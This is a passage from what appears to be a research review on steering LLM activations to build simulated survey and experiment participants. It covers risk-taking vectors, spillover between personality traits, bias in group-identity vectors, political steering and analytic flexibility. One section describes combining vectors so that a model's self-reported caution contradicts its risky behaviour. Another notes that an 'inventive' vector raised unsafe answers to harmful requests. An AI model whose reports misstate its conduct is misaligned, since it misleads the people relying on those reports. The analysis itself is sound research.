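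By contrast, vectors built from the model's own choices changed its play in every test but hardly changed its answers to the questionnaires. They kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task, so a vector built from card choices barely changed the number of pumps. These vectors therefore don't represent a general appetite for risk.

The risk-taking vectors may not represent an attitude to risk at all. A sensible player turns over more cards when there are few loss cards, so a vector that contrasts boards the model played boldly with boards it played cautiously may partly encode "this board is safe". Steering would then change the model's estimate of the odds but not its willingness to accept them. The lottery probe of Fan and colleagues may have the same problem.

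Zhu, Yan and Griffiths's results with gambles fit this pattern, but Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, built from written answers, did change how much money a model gave away. Kocielnik and colleagues tested a risk vector built in much the same way, and it did not change behaviour. Altruism may be easier to steer than risk-taking, or Sun and Zhang's effect might have looked smaller if they had compared it with the effect of random directions.

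Steering as such doesn't cause the gap between self-report and behaviour. When the researchers put the same texts in the prompt instead of turning them into vectors, the methods ranked similarly in their effects on both.

Simulated participants whose questionnaire answers don't match their behaviour may resemble people in that respect. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large human study by Frey and others in which people's answers were consistent across risk questionnaires, but their behaviour in tasks correlated only weakly with those answers and with their behaviour in other tasks. The mismatch is still a problem for experimenters, who often use a questionnaire to check that a manipulation worked. A steered model could pass that check and then behave exactly as it would have without steering.

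### How much of the effect was wording

Vectors built from task instructions seemed to be an exception, because they changed both self-report and behaviour. One instruction was "Flip as many cards as possible", and its opposite was to flip very few. The difference between them may encode large numbers as much as risk.

To test this, the researchers built twelve "shortcut" directions for features such as quantities, task wording, answer format and a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. They removed these directions from each steering vector before adding it to the model, using the same subtraction as in the deletion test for truth directions.

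The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (interval 18% to 47%), and the remaining effect did not stand out from that of random directions at any strength. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect, so a preference for large numbers explains much less of it.

The 32% figure may make the instructions look less effective than they are. In the card task, taking more risk means turning over more cards, so removing the quantity directions may also remove part of the intended behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge. A task in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would separate risk-taking from quantity. The researchers' list of shortcuts is also incomplete, which biases the figure in the opposite direction, because any shortcut they missed still contributes to the remaining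 effect.

The self-report vectors and the behaviour vectors had little in common, and removing what they shared left 92% to 102% of their effects, depending on the source. Several different directions could also produce each kind of effect, so there was no single "risk-taking direction".

A more drastic change, deleting directions from the model's activations at every layer while it answered, did show some dependence. Effects fell to between 32% and 61% of their original size. This might reflect a common mechanism for risk, but it might equally come from damage to the process that produces numerical answers. Deleting the shortcut directions in the same way also changed the questionnaire answers of unsteered models.

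### Making report and conduct contradict each other

Because the two kinds of vector are nearly independent, a researcher can combine them as desired. Kocielnik and colleagues took a behaviour vector B and a self-report vector S, both of length 1, and formed

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

The researchers varied β, the weight on self-report, from 0.3 to 0.7 and rescaled the resulting vector to a standard length. With s = +1, the vector pushes both behaviour and self-report towards risk. With s = −1, it pushes behaviour towards risk and self-report towards caution, and subtracting it reverses both effects.

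When both parts pushed the same way, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. With the sign flipped, they moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases, compared with 8.5% before the flip. The rate of opposite movement after the flip was between 69% and 89% in each of the four models. A simulated participant could turn over more cards while rating itself more cautious.

The models differed in how easily steering could make their self-reports contradict their conduct. In Qwen, a vector designed to separate self-report from conduct reached its target as often as one designed to align them, but in Ministral it did so 29 percentage points less often. Contradictions were harder to produce when the behaviour vector also shifted self-report slightly in the same direction. Self-report and conduct are therefore linked, but too weakly to prevent contradictions in any of the models.

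This could be useful in simulation, for example to create respondents who overstate their caution and test whether a survey's other questions reveal it. Researchers usually want participants whose behaviour matches what they say, and combining the vectors can achieve that too. But because this method steers words and behaviour separately, the match may disappear in a task for which nobody has built a behaviour vector.

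All this evidence concerns one trait, single decisions and fairly small models. The card results are more reliable than the balloon results because the models put about 98% of the probability on a plain number in the card task but only about 4% in the balloon task, where they usually began their answers another way.

### A measure of selective control

A steering vector meant to change one behavior may also change others. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of spillover. The researchers set personas with prompts rather than steering vectors, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering, but they show how hard it is to change one attribute of a simulated person without changing others.

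Suppose a simulated shopper chooses between two phone cases that differ only in colour, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. The researchers ask once with a persona that likes risk and once with a persona that dislikes it. They measure how much the answers differ by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in probability over all the options:

S = ½ · Σ |P(option, likes risk) − P(option, dislikes risk)|

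If the risk-lover chooses the bright case 70% of the time and the cautious shopper 40% of the time,

S = ½ · (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30

With two options, S is the difference between the two personas in how often the shopper picks a given option. Ren and colleagues count anything above 0.15 as a shift, so this example fails. A shopper who picks the bright case 70% of the time with both personas scores zero and passes. The shopper counts as having no colour preference if attitude to risk makes no difference to the choice, even if it doesn't choose each colour half the time.

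The researchers calculated S separately for each order of the options and then averaged the results, which keeps opposite shifts from canceling out. If liking risk raises the bright case's share by 30 points when that case comes first and lowers it by 30 points when it comes second, averaging the answers before comparing them would give a shift of zero. Averaging the two distances gives 0.30.

A model could get a perfect score by ignoring the persona, so Ren and colleagues also checked that the persona still changed choices about risk itself, such as whether to take on a region with variable or stable sales.

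### Stating that a person has no preference

If a prompt describes only a person's attitude to risk, a shift in colour choice isn't necessarily an error, because people who enjoy risk may also like brighter colours. The test is stricter when the prompt also specifies the person's colour preference. Ren and colleagues either gave the person a definite taste ("strongly prefers muted, understated finishes") or stated that the person had no consistent leaning.

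They tried both on 477 simulated decisions with five open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-24B, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. With a definite taste in the prompt, no more than 3.6% of decisions shifted in any model. With "no preference", between 37.7% and 76.3% still shifted, depending on the model. A second set of 160 newly written questions gave similar results, with 51% to 81% shifting. (For that set, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B replaced Qwen2.5-32B.)

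The shifts were almost always in the same direction as when the prompt left the preference out. This suggests that the models associate risk with bright colours, and that stating indifference in the prompt doesn't remove the association. Stating a definite preference works much better, but a simulation also needs people who have no preference.

Changing how patient the persona was also altered choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, so the link isn't limited to attributes that both vary in intensity, as risk and brightness do. But the results varied between models when the choice was between equally saturated reds and blues. OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B hardly shifted, while Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3.5-9B shifted on more than four fifths of the 40 questions. Researchers therefore need to test the model and attributes that their study will use.

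In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model shifted its choice even though it correctly reported the stated lack of preference at least 90% of the time, so forgetting the instruction doesn't explain the shifts. As with risk-taking, the model's reports about the persona poorly predicted the persona's choices.

The researchers also tried prompts with long life stories, explicit instructions not to infer one preference from another, and a rule to take the first option in a tie, but these did little to reduce the shifts. With detailed life stories, 40.5% to 71.1% of decisions still shifted. Offering "indifferent" as a third answer sometimes left the shifts in place, but in OLMo-2-32B it removed most of the persona's effect on risk choices.

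Stating the muted preference (or its equivalent for other attributes) in the prompt also reduced the effect of Qwen3-32B's risk persona on the intended choices to 82% of its original size. A taste for muted colours made the simulated person less willing to take on the variable sales region, so a stated taste can also spill over into choices about risk.

### A label that changed the result

These shifts would matter less if they affected only choices of phone case. Ren and colleagues also ran a simulated investment experiment with 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one. They told the model that the investor had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were assigned at random. The treatment effect was the increase in the probability of choosing the volatile fund when the persona changed from disliking risk to liking it.

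Averaged over the five models, the effect of risk attitude was 0.950 when the volatile fund had the vivid label and the stable fund the muted one. Swapping the labels reduced it to 0.695. The funds' returns were identical in both versions, so the irrelevant labels changed the estimate by 25.5 percentage points. An economist who happened to test only the first version would have reported a much stronger effect than one who tested only the second.

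The average combines three models with a large gap between the two versions and two with a gap near zero or slightly negative. The models probably had not misread the funds, because they identified the more volatile one 99% of the time. Large gaps remained when the models were told to ignore the brochure's colour.

Experimenters normally correct for such biases by using each arrangement of labels in half of the trials. This cancels the gap on average, but in four of the five models the balanced estimate was still less than 90% of the estimate without labels. Leaving out irrelevant details is safer than balancing them, though it isn't always possible in a realistic task.

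### Blocking the unwanted influence inside the model

Ren and colleagues then looked for where the attitude to risk influences the colour choice. There are two likely routes through the model's attention heads. The statement about risk could change how the model processes the statement of no preference. Or the model could process both statements correctly, then attend to the statement about risk again while comparing the two phone cases.

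The researchers tested these explanations by blocking the heads' access to particular parts of the prompt, using 80 questions per model. Blocking the first route often made the shifts larger. Blocking the second reduced the average shift by 72.1% to 87.8%, depending on the model. The models still reported the lack of preference correctly at least 97.7% of the time. Blocking random heads or random parts of the prompt had weak or inconsistent effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

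Unfortunately, the model also needs to read the same statement to answer questions about risk. The table shows the average across the five models as the researchers blocked more of the heads that contributed most.

| Heads blocked | Average shift in other choices | Share of intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 100% |
| Top 20% | 0.096 | 52% |
| All | 0.065 | 3% |

Blocking every head kept the colour choices nearly stable because it left the simulated person with almost no attitude to risk. Blocking only the top 5% of heads preserved 77% to 100% of the intended effect but reduced the shifts in colour choice only modestly. No setting both preserved the intended effect well and kept the colour choices stable in all five models.

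Deleting directions from the activations removed more of the unwanted shift from ratings than from choices between two options. When the models rated items on a seven-point scale, deleting a small set of directions removed 56% to 86% of the unwanted shift and kept 86% to 99% of the intended effect. When they chose between two options, the same deletion removed only 13% to 31% of the shift. The researchers suggest this is because ratings always depend on the same scale, while each choice requires a new comparison between particular options. Steered surveys may therefore be easier to correct if they ask for ratings rather than choices.

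It is uncertain how steered personas would do on this test. Steering adds no statement to the prompt that the model could apply to an unrelated question. But a vector added to every token is also present when the model chooses a phone case, so it could influence that choice more directly. The experimenter can switch the vector off for questions about colour, but this doesn't help with the investment experiment, where risk and colour are part of one decision.

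### Personality traits that move together

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) give more direct evidence of spillover under steering. They built one vector for each of the Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They steered each model up and down along every vector and interviewed it with a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They measured the effect on each trait as the score when steered up minus the score when steered down, so it can't exceed 4 points.

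Steering Llama towards openness with the original vectors raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. The vectors overlapped, so the researchers tried to separate the traits by making the five vectors perpendicular. The table gives the results for Llama with the perpendicular vectors.

| Trait steered | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
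| Openness | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | 3.3 |

The openness vector raised extraversion slightly more than openness, and the agreeableness vector changed every trait by at least 2.4 points. Selective vectors would have produced large numbers only on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. An experimenter who used the agreeableness vector to study agreeableness would in effect be comparing a pleasant, curious, organised, sociable and calm participant with one who was none of those things.

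Some of this might come from the judge. A language model may score a cheerful, fluent answer highly on every trait except neuroticism, much as people do when they like someone. But the judge distinguished some traits, since it rated the model as less extraverted when it was steered towards conscientiousness. Bhandari and colleagues did not use human raters or test random steering directions, either of which would have helped to show how much of the pattern came from the trait vectors.

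The traits also responded differently in the two models. The neuroticism vector had a strong effect in Llama, but in Ministral it moved neuroticism by at most 0.7 points across the main comparisons. It moved neuroticism by about zero once the vectors were perpendicular, so overlap with the other trait vectors had not been masking a stronger effect.

The method used to make vectors perpendicular also affects the results. One common procedure goes through the vectors in order and removes from each whatever it shares with the ones before it. In Llama, this reversed the effects of two vectors, so steering towards conscientiousness or extraversion lowered each trait, by 3.0 and 3.1 points respectively. A vector's label may therefore no longer describe its effect. Fluency was also lower with the modified vectors, although the comparison uses figures for the original vectors from the researchers'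 previous paper.

### Weaker interference in Qwen

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with the ten personality vectors mentioned earlier, which they tested on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering the model towards "nervous" at a strength of 2 raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale and its carelessness score by 15.4. The spillover was 18%, compared with more than 100% for the openness vector in Llama.

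In another test, the researchers kept the "outgoing" vector constant and varied the "compassionate" one from −1 to 2. Agreeableness ranged from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed within about a point of its value without the second vector. The test was easy in some ways, because Qwen already scored 91 for agreeableness before the second vector was added. The trait had little room to rise, and a small effect on the intended trait is likely to come with a small effect on others.

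The spillover was also fairly predictable. The "inventive" vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and the "nervous" vector alone raised it by 7.7. Adding both raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. If spillover generally adds up like this, a researcher could measure it once for every trait and then correct for it, but a single example at moderate strengths isn't enough to establish that. When the strength of the "nervous" vector went from 1 to 2, its effect on carelessness exactly doubled, while its effect on nervousness more than doubled.

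Some of the ten vectors overlap more than this result might suggest. The cosine similarity was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the training text. An experimenter who wanted a sociable but meticulous participant would have to check whether the "outgoing" vector also made the participant less meticulous.

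The two studies' results may differ because they used different models, ways of building vectors and steering strengths. Bhandari and colleagues also measured every trait under every vector, while Feng and colleagues tested for spillover in only a few combinations. However, Feng's team checked its language model judge against three human experts on 200 answers, and the ratings correlated at 0.91. Together, the results suggest that interference can be severe in some models and modest in others, and that a researcher can't predict it from the trait's name.

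Steering a personality trait can also change behaviour that no personality questionnaire covers. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen a standard set of harmful requests, and it responded unsafely 25.3% of the time without steering, 29.8% with the "inventive" vector and 20.5% with its opposite, "consistent". The differences are small, but they suggest that a chatbot steered towards inventiveness in a human trial could also become a little easier to misuse.

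Steering changes some traits much more than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited 53 persona vectors on two open-weight models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering raised hyperbole by 42 points and impoliteness by 41, but it slightly lowered respectfulness, which the model already showed by default. When the researchers paired traits, the outcome depended on whether each trait was already a default or could be amplified by steering. Combining an amplified trait with a default one is therefore likely to give an unbalanced mixture.

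Describing some traits in the prompt might hold them in place while the researcher steers another. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode its steering vectors. This is a problem if the cues contradict the vector, but it could help keep other traits fixed. The prompt would probably have to give each of those traits a definite level, because Ren and colleagues found that "no particular leaning" did little to hold a preference still. They also found that a firm description of one attribute sometimes weakened another, so it may help to measure the steered trait again after adding the descriptions.

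## Bias when a steered persona stands for a social group

Overlap between traits becomes a more serious problem when the steering vector represents a social group, such as women, pensioners, Mexicans or Republicans. Members share a label but differ in most other respects, so the vector has no single trait to isolate and captures whatever the model associates with the label.

Prompted personas already have two problems with bias, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson described in 2025 and Ma (2026) summarises in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*. One is misportrayal, where the answers reflect outsiders' stereotypes of a group instead of its members' own views. The other is flattening, where the model tends to give the most probable answer and so makes the group's members too similar. Steering could produce both problems, though in different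 ways.

### What a group vector contains

The simplest gender vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that say "you are a woman" and on prompts that say "you are a man", so it isn't based on real women's answers. If the model portrays women as more generous than men, part of the vector will represent generosity, and adding it will make a simulated participant give more. An economist who then reports that women give more is describing how the model portrays women.

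Researchers can reduce the problem by using data from real people, but the result then depends on which people they choose. A vector built from politicians' tweets represents how politicians write, and most Republican voters write differently. The groups may also differ in other ways. If the older people in a sample are also poorer, an age vector will partly represent income. Randomly assigning the other attributes when building the vector, as Ma does, avoids this confusion but doesn't remove associations the model learned in training.

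A group vector may also fail to produce a recognisable member of the group, given Bas and Novak's poor results for types of person.

### A higher average with no more variety

Suppose five real members of a group rate a policy from 0 to 10, and five simulated members rate it too low on average and agree with each other too much. A researcher corrects the average by adding a vector that raises every simulated answer by 2 points.

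| | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real members | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.83 |
| Simulated, unsteered | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Simulated, all raised by 2 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Simulated, raised by −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.83 |

The steered group has the right mean, but its answers are no more varied than before. Two of the five real members gave the policy 4 or less, and none of the steered ones did. Adding a constant to every answer leaves the variance unchanged.

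The missing variety also exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose a second group has a mean of 4, and the standard deviation in both groups is 2.83 in reality but 0.63 in the simulation. The 2-point gap between the groups is then 0.7 standard deviations among real people but 3.2 among simulated ones. Even with the right averages, the simulation makes the groups seem to hardly overlap.

Real rating scales have a minimum and a maximum, so strong steering can also reduce the variety in the unsteered answers. Raising those answers by 7 points would put all five simulated members at 10, the top of the scale. With yes-or-no questions, variety is lost with weaker steering because each simulated person can only switch from one answer to the other.

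### Race and the vote in a survey of Americans

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes this effect in a simulated election. The researchers had a 32-layer Llama model predict how people voted in 2020 from their profiles in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey. They built a race vector by contrasting the activations for 100 White voters with those for 100 voters who identified as Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander. They added this vector at layer 16 while the model predicted the votes of 200 people.

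| Steering strength | Predicted Democratic share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 8 | 100% |

The real Democratic share among these people was also 58%. The race vector contains a prediction about votes, which at high strengths overrides everything else in a person's profile. Real minority voters lean towards the Democrats but don't vote for them unanimously. The text also became less fluent at high strengths, so general disruption may have contributed to the collapse.

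The researchers chose a strength of 1, the largest that kept the overall share within 10 points of the unsteered model's. This rule prevents the collapse, but it doesn't test whether steering makes the predictions for any racial group more accurate. The overall share can also be correct when the group predictions are wrong. If a model overestimates the Democratic vote by 10 points in one group and underestimates it by 10 points in another group of equal size, the errors cancel out. A vector that moves everyone towards the Democrats will then increase the first error and reduce the second.

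### Gender in the dictator game

Ma tested gender steering on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a version of the dictator game. Each player starts with $20, and the model decides how much to transfer. Ma randomized four parts of the prompt in each of 1,000 games: the model's gender, its age (from 20 to 60), whether the two players would meet afterwards, and whether the game was framed as giving or as a choice between giving and taking.

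The model passed an arithmetic check in 571 of these games, and in those it always gave either nothing or $10. The odds of a transfer were 2.9 times as high with the "give" framing and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. The odds were 1.24 times as high for women as for men, but this difference was not statistically significant. Age had almost no effect.

Ma computed a vector for each of these four variables but steered only with the gender one. The method first removes from the gender vector what it shares with the other three. It then keeps only the part that lies along a "decision vector" d, the difference between the model's average activations when it gives $10 and when it gives nothing:

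p = [(v·d) / (d·d)] · d

Ma chose this step so that steering would affect the decision and not the style of the answer. But p is a multiple of d, so the gender vector determines only its length and sign, and all other information about gender is lost. The same procedure applied to age would give a vector along the same line. The experiment therefore pushes the model towards or away from giving, which is different from making it more female.

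Ma ran 1,000 games for each of 1,891 combinations of steering strength and layer (61 strengths at each of 31 layers) and measured how much a female persona raised the odds of a transfer. The gender effect was significant in 320 combinations and positive in 315 of those, even though half of the strengths steered in the opposite direction. The correlation between steering strength and the gender effect was below 0.05. Ma attributes the lack of a pattern to complex interactions inside the model.

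Chance is a simpler explanation. The gender coefficient without steering was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If 0.211 were the true value and steering did nothing, about a fifth of the combinations would still give a significant result, nearly all of them positive. Ma found significant results in about a sixth. The number of games that passed the arithmetic check also had a standard deviation of 15.3 across combinations, almost exactly the 15.4 expected from chance.

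The study therefore doesn't show that researchers can strengthen or weaken a gender effect. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of selective control, although Ma reports that 284 of the 320 significant combinations left the effects of the other variables unchanged. Ma doesn't claim that the results match human behaviour and recommends comparing any steered simulation with human data.

### Political ideology and party

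The evidence that steering can change a simulated person's politics is much stronger. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They asked each model to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, mostly members of Congress, and recorded the output of every attention head. They then trained probes on these outputs to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on voting records and run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

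For politicians the probes had not seen, predictions from the best single heads had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Non-linear probes did little better. The probes had learned more than a list of politicians' names, since without further training they also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets that the models imitated, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

Kim and colleagues used the probe weights to steer the models as they wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays for political slant, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. On gun control and climate change, steering towards liberal views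 also made the essays longer. In a study of how much liberals and conservatives have to say on these subjects, steering itself would therefore introduce a difference between the two groups.

The researchers did not compare the essays with voters' opinions. Although their labels come from real votes, the activations come from the models' imitations of politicians, who hold more consistent views than most of the people they represent. Zhang later applied the same kind of ideological steering to simulated voting preferences, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*.

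In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) built a party vector for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, a probe scored the Republican tweet higher than the Democratic one in about 94% of random pairs, compared with about 72% for a difference in means. The two methods would therefore give quite different "Republican" vectors from the same tweets.

Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's answers to many political questions. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer health care, and when steered right, with a "nightmare for taxpayers". But when Tam steered it right on repealing Obamacare, it argued against repeal. Tam mainly gives examples, so it is unclear how often such reversals occur.

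The party vector also affected some answers unrelated to policy. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Answers about cars and home energy were unaffected. Party and place are related among real Americans, so this isn't simply an error. But a simulated population in which every Republican prefers Omaha leaves out Republicans who prefer Seattle.

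Some of the difference between the parties' tweets is only writing style. One SAE feature responded to numbered lists, formal questions and citations, and 18 of the 20 tweets Tam tallied for it were Republican. The model's usual balanced, list-like answers activate this feature, so they score as slightly Republican even though they take no side. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn more generally in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can combine separate concepts, and use several dimensions instead.

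### Partisanship beneath neutral answers

A chat model that gives balanced answers may still represent partisanship internally. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training. On 84 prompts, the earlier model often took a side, while the assistant listed arguments from both sides. Tam also used a probe trained on the assistant to score both models along a party direction. The assistant's scores covered less than a quarter of the earlier model's range, but the earlier model's scores can't be read as degrees of partisanship because the probe wasn't trained on that model.

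Tam identified five SAE features for partisan policy arguments, and none was active in the assistant on any of the 84 prompts. Raising a feature for progressive advocacy or for attacks on Joe Biden made the earlier model write partisan text but left the assistant's answers balanced. Tam concludes that the training disconnected these features from the output without removing them.

That conclusion may be too strong, because steering along the full party direction did produce partisan text in the same assistant. At the highest strength Tam tested, the policy features moved the party score by about 1.5 at most, while the full direction moved it by 12. Stronger steering along the features might also have worked. In simulation research, then, a feature with a suitable label can have no visible effect in a chat model even when steering with a probe for the same concept works well.

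### Correcting a model's default slant

Steering might correct a model whose simulated voters are too liberal. All three of Kim and colleagues' models wrote liberal-sounding essays by default, and positive steering strengths moved the essays to the right. Tam argues that the liberal lean in earlier studies may come from questionnaires that force the model to choose, since the assistant's free text was balanced. Kim and colleagues' essays had to continue the words "I believe that", which also presses a model to take a position. Simulated surveys usually force a choice too, so their results may lean liberal even if the model's free text is balanced.

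Prompts don't always overcome a slant. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers trained models towards one side of six dimensions, then prompted them to take the other side. The more of this training a model had received, the less often the prompt worked. When the prompt failed on multiple-choice questions, the model gave its trained answer, whichever side it was prompted to take. Steering might work better in such a model because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, but the study didn't test steering vectors.

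Deleting the party direction is a less promising remedy. In Tam's examples, the model then described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but its answer on Medicare for All still sounded conservative and its answer on repealing Obamacare still sounded liberal. The slant may be spread across several directions, or later layers may restore it.

Tuning the steering strength to match a survey could correct a single national average, but correcting the averages of several groups would take a separate strength for each group.

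### A different strength for each person

As with the lottery, a different push for each simulated person could restore the missing variety, which is what happens in the last row of the table of ratings. If the researcher draws the pushes independently of the unsteered answers, the variances add up:

variance of steered answers = variance of unsteered answers + variance of pushes

In the example, the real answers have a variance of 8 and the simulated answers have a variance of 0.4, so the shifts from steering need a variance of 7.6, or a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The researcher can find the steering strengths that produce these shifts by measuring how far each strength moves the answers.

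Anthis and colleagues propose steering individual simulated people in this way, with vectors for attributes such as race, gender or conservatism. They also suggest steering with random directions, which would make the answers more varied, but there is no reason to expect them to vary as people's answers do. Neither Ma, Kim and colleagues nor Tam tested these proposals. Each of their studies used the same steering strength for every simulated person or essay in a condition.

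Giving each simulated person a single steering strength can also make their views too consistent. Suppose a survey has two questions like the one in the example, one on immigration and one on abortion, and the same steering strength shifts a person's answers to both. If the unsteered answers are unrelated, the steered ones will have a correlation of 7.6/8, or 0.95. People who are conservative on immigration will then be almost equally conservative on abortion, and few will combine liberal and conservative views. It would help to use a separate vector for each issue and draw the strengths with the same correlations as the answers in a real survey.

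Research on prompted personas offers ways to choose such values. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a person's demographics and then draws psychological attributes, such as a tendency to reflect before answering, from distributions based on published studies, so two simulated women of the same age can have quite different attributes. Researchers could draw steering strengths the same way. With GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the paper's prompted personas did well at simulating belief in misinformation and opinions of AI tools, but simpler personas sometimes did better on income redistribution.

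Another option is to choose among simulated people after they have answered. Hu and colleagues, who compared public persona collections with a million human personality tests, also built a pool of more than 160,000 personas from social media posts. They gave each persona a weight,

w = density of its answers among people / density of its answers among personas

and kept the 70% with the highest weights. They then sampled from these, favouring personas whose answers were close to real people's. A persona with answers that are common among people but rare in the pool gets a high weight. This reduced the mismatch with human data on seven evaluation tasks. Researchers could apply the same weights to a large pool of steered participants, but only if steering has already produced some of the unusual ones, since a persona that never appears in the pool cannot be selected.

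## Distorted findings and misuse, and the checks against them

A researcher can give a simulated population almost any average and spread by choosing steering strengths, and so can end up choosing the study's result. This can happen through honest error as easily as through fraud, and it is hard to notice because each step looks reasonable.

### Circular inference

Suppose a researcher strengthens a "risk-taking" feature, sees the model choose more gambles and concludes that an appetite for risk makes people gamble. The conclusion may be true, but this experiment is no evidence for it. It tested only whether the feature controls the model's behavior, and it could hardly have come out differently, because the researcher chose the feature for making the model gamble and would have dropped it otherwise.

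Prompted personas can create the same circularity. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve simulated studies for companies. In one, 200 simulated specialists from each of four professions reviewed the same patient record for a clinical trial. The pharmacists gave priority to the compatibility of the patient's medicines, and the molecular specialists to genetic confirmation. The researchers measured the link between profession and priority with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. V was 0.928 with the persona descriptions and 0.063 without them.

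The descriptions therefore produced nearly all of the difference, and a value so close to 1 suggests that the model was acting out four job titles. Real pharmacists probably disagree among themselves more than the simulated ones did. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test with people, which is reasonable.

A steering study avoids circular reasoning when it tests a prediction about behavior that played no part in building or tuning the vector. In standard economic models of job search, a cautious person accepts a lower wage than a bold one, because holding out for a better offer is a gamble. A researcher could build a caution vector from lottery choices, set its strength using lotteries alone, and then test whether the steered model accepts lower wages in a simulated job search. The prediction could fail if, for example, the vector made the model reluctant to commit, because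 the model would then hold out longer.

A prediction could be correct for a reason other than the intended trait. A vector that also makes the participant more agreeable, for example, might lead it to accept early offers out of politeness. The researcher should therefore measure agreeableness, patience and other relevant traits at the same steering strength, and run the usual comparison with random directions. A strong prompt baseline, such as a detailed description of a cautious person, also helps. The prompt and the vector are likely to have different side effects, so a result that appears with both is less likely to come from a side effect of either.

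If a prediction is wrong, either the theory or the vector could be at fault. The risk vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from a model's own choices hardly affected a second task. So the researcher would first have to show that the caution vector still works in the job-search setting, perhaps by offering the model a choice between a secure job and a better-paid one that might end.

Even a correct prediction is evidence only about the model, which was probably trained on economics textbooks and may be reproducing the theory rather than how job seekers behave. Hullman and colleagues suggest using SAEs to form hypotheses about what people react to in an experiment, then testing those hypotheses in further studies with people.

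### Many results from one question

Steering adds several choices to those any simulation requires. Suppose a researcher could reasonably choose from five layers, four steering strengths, three features, four wordings of the question and two LLM judges. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 480 ways to run the same study. If the trait has no effect on the outcome, each version has a 5% chance of a statistically significant result by the usual standard, so about 24 versions would show one. Because the versions resemble one another, they amount to fewer than 480 independent tries, but even 20 independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

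Researchers also choose how many runs to do. Suppose a vector raises the share of gambles from 50% to 52%. With 400 runs per condition, a difference that small could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is highly significant (p ≈ 0.005), and the extra runs are easy to add. But the result shows only that the model's behaviour changed slightly, and many disturbances would have the same effect.

Changing the steering strength can even reverse a finding. With Yap's tool-use vector, a researcher who used a strength of 2 and another who used 3 could have reported opposite effects. Fan and colleagues admit that deciding how far to raise a feature is "more art than standardized practice".

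Direct evidence on this flexibility comes from prompted personas. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 real people who had answered two psychological scales. One measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately, for a total of 252 combinations.

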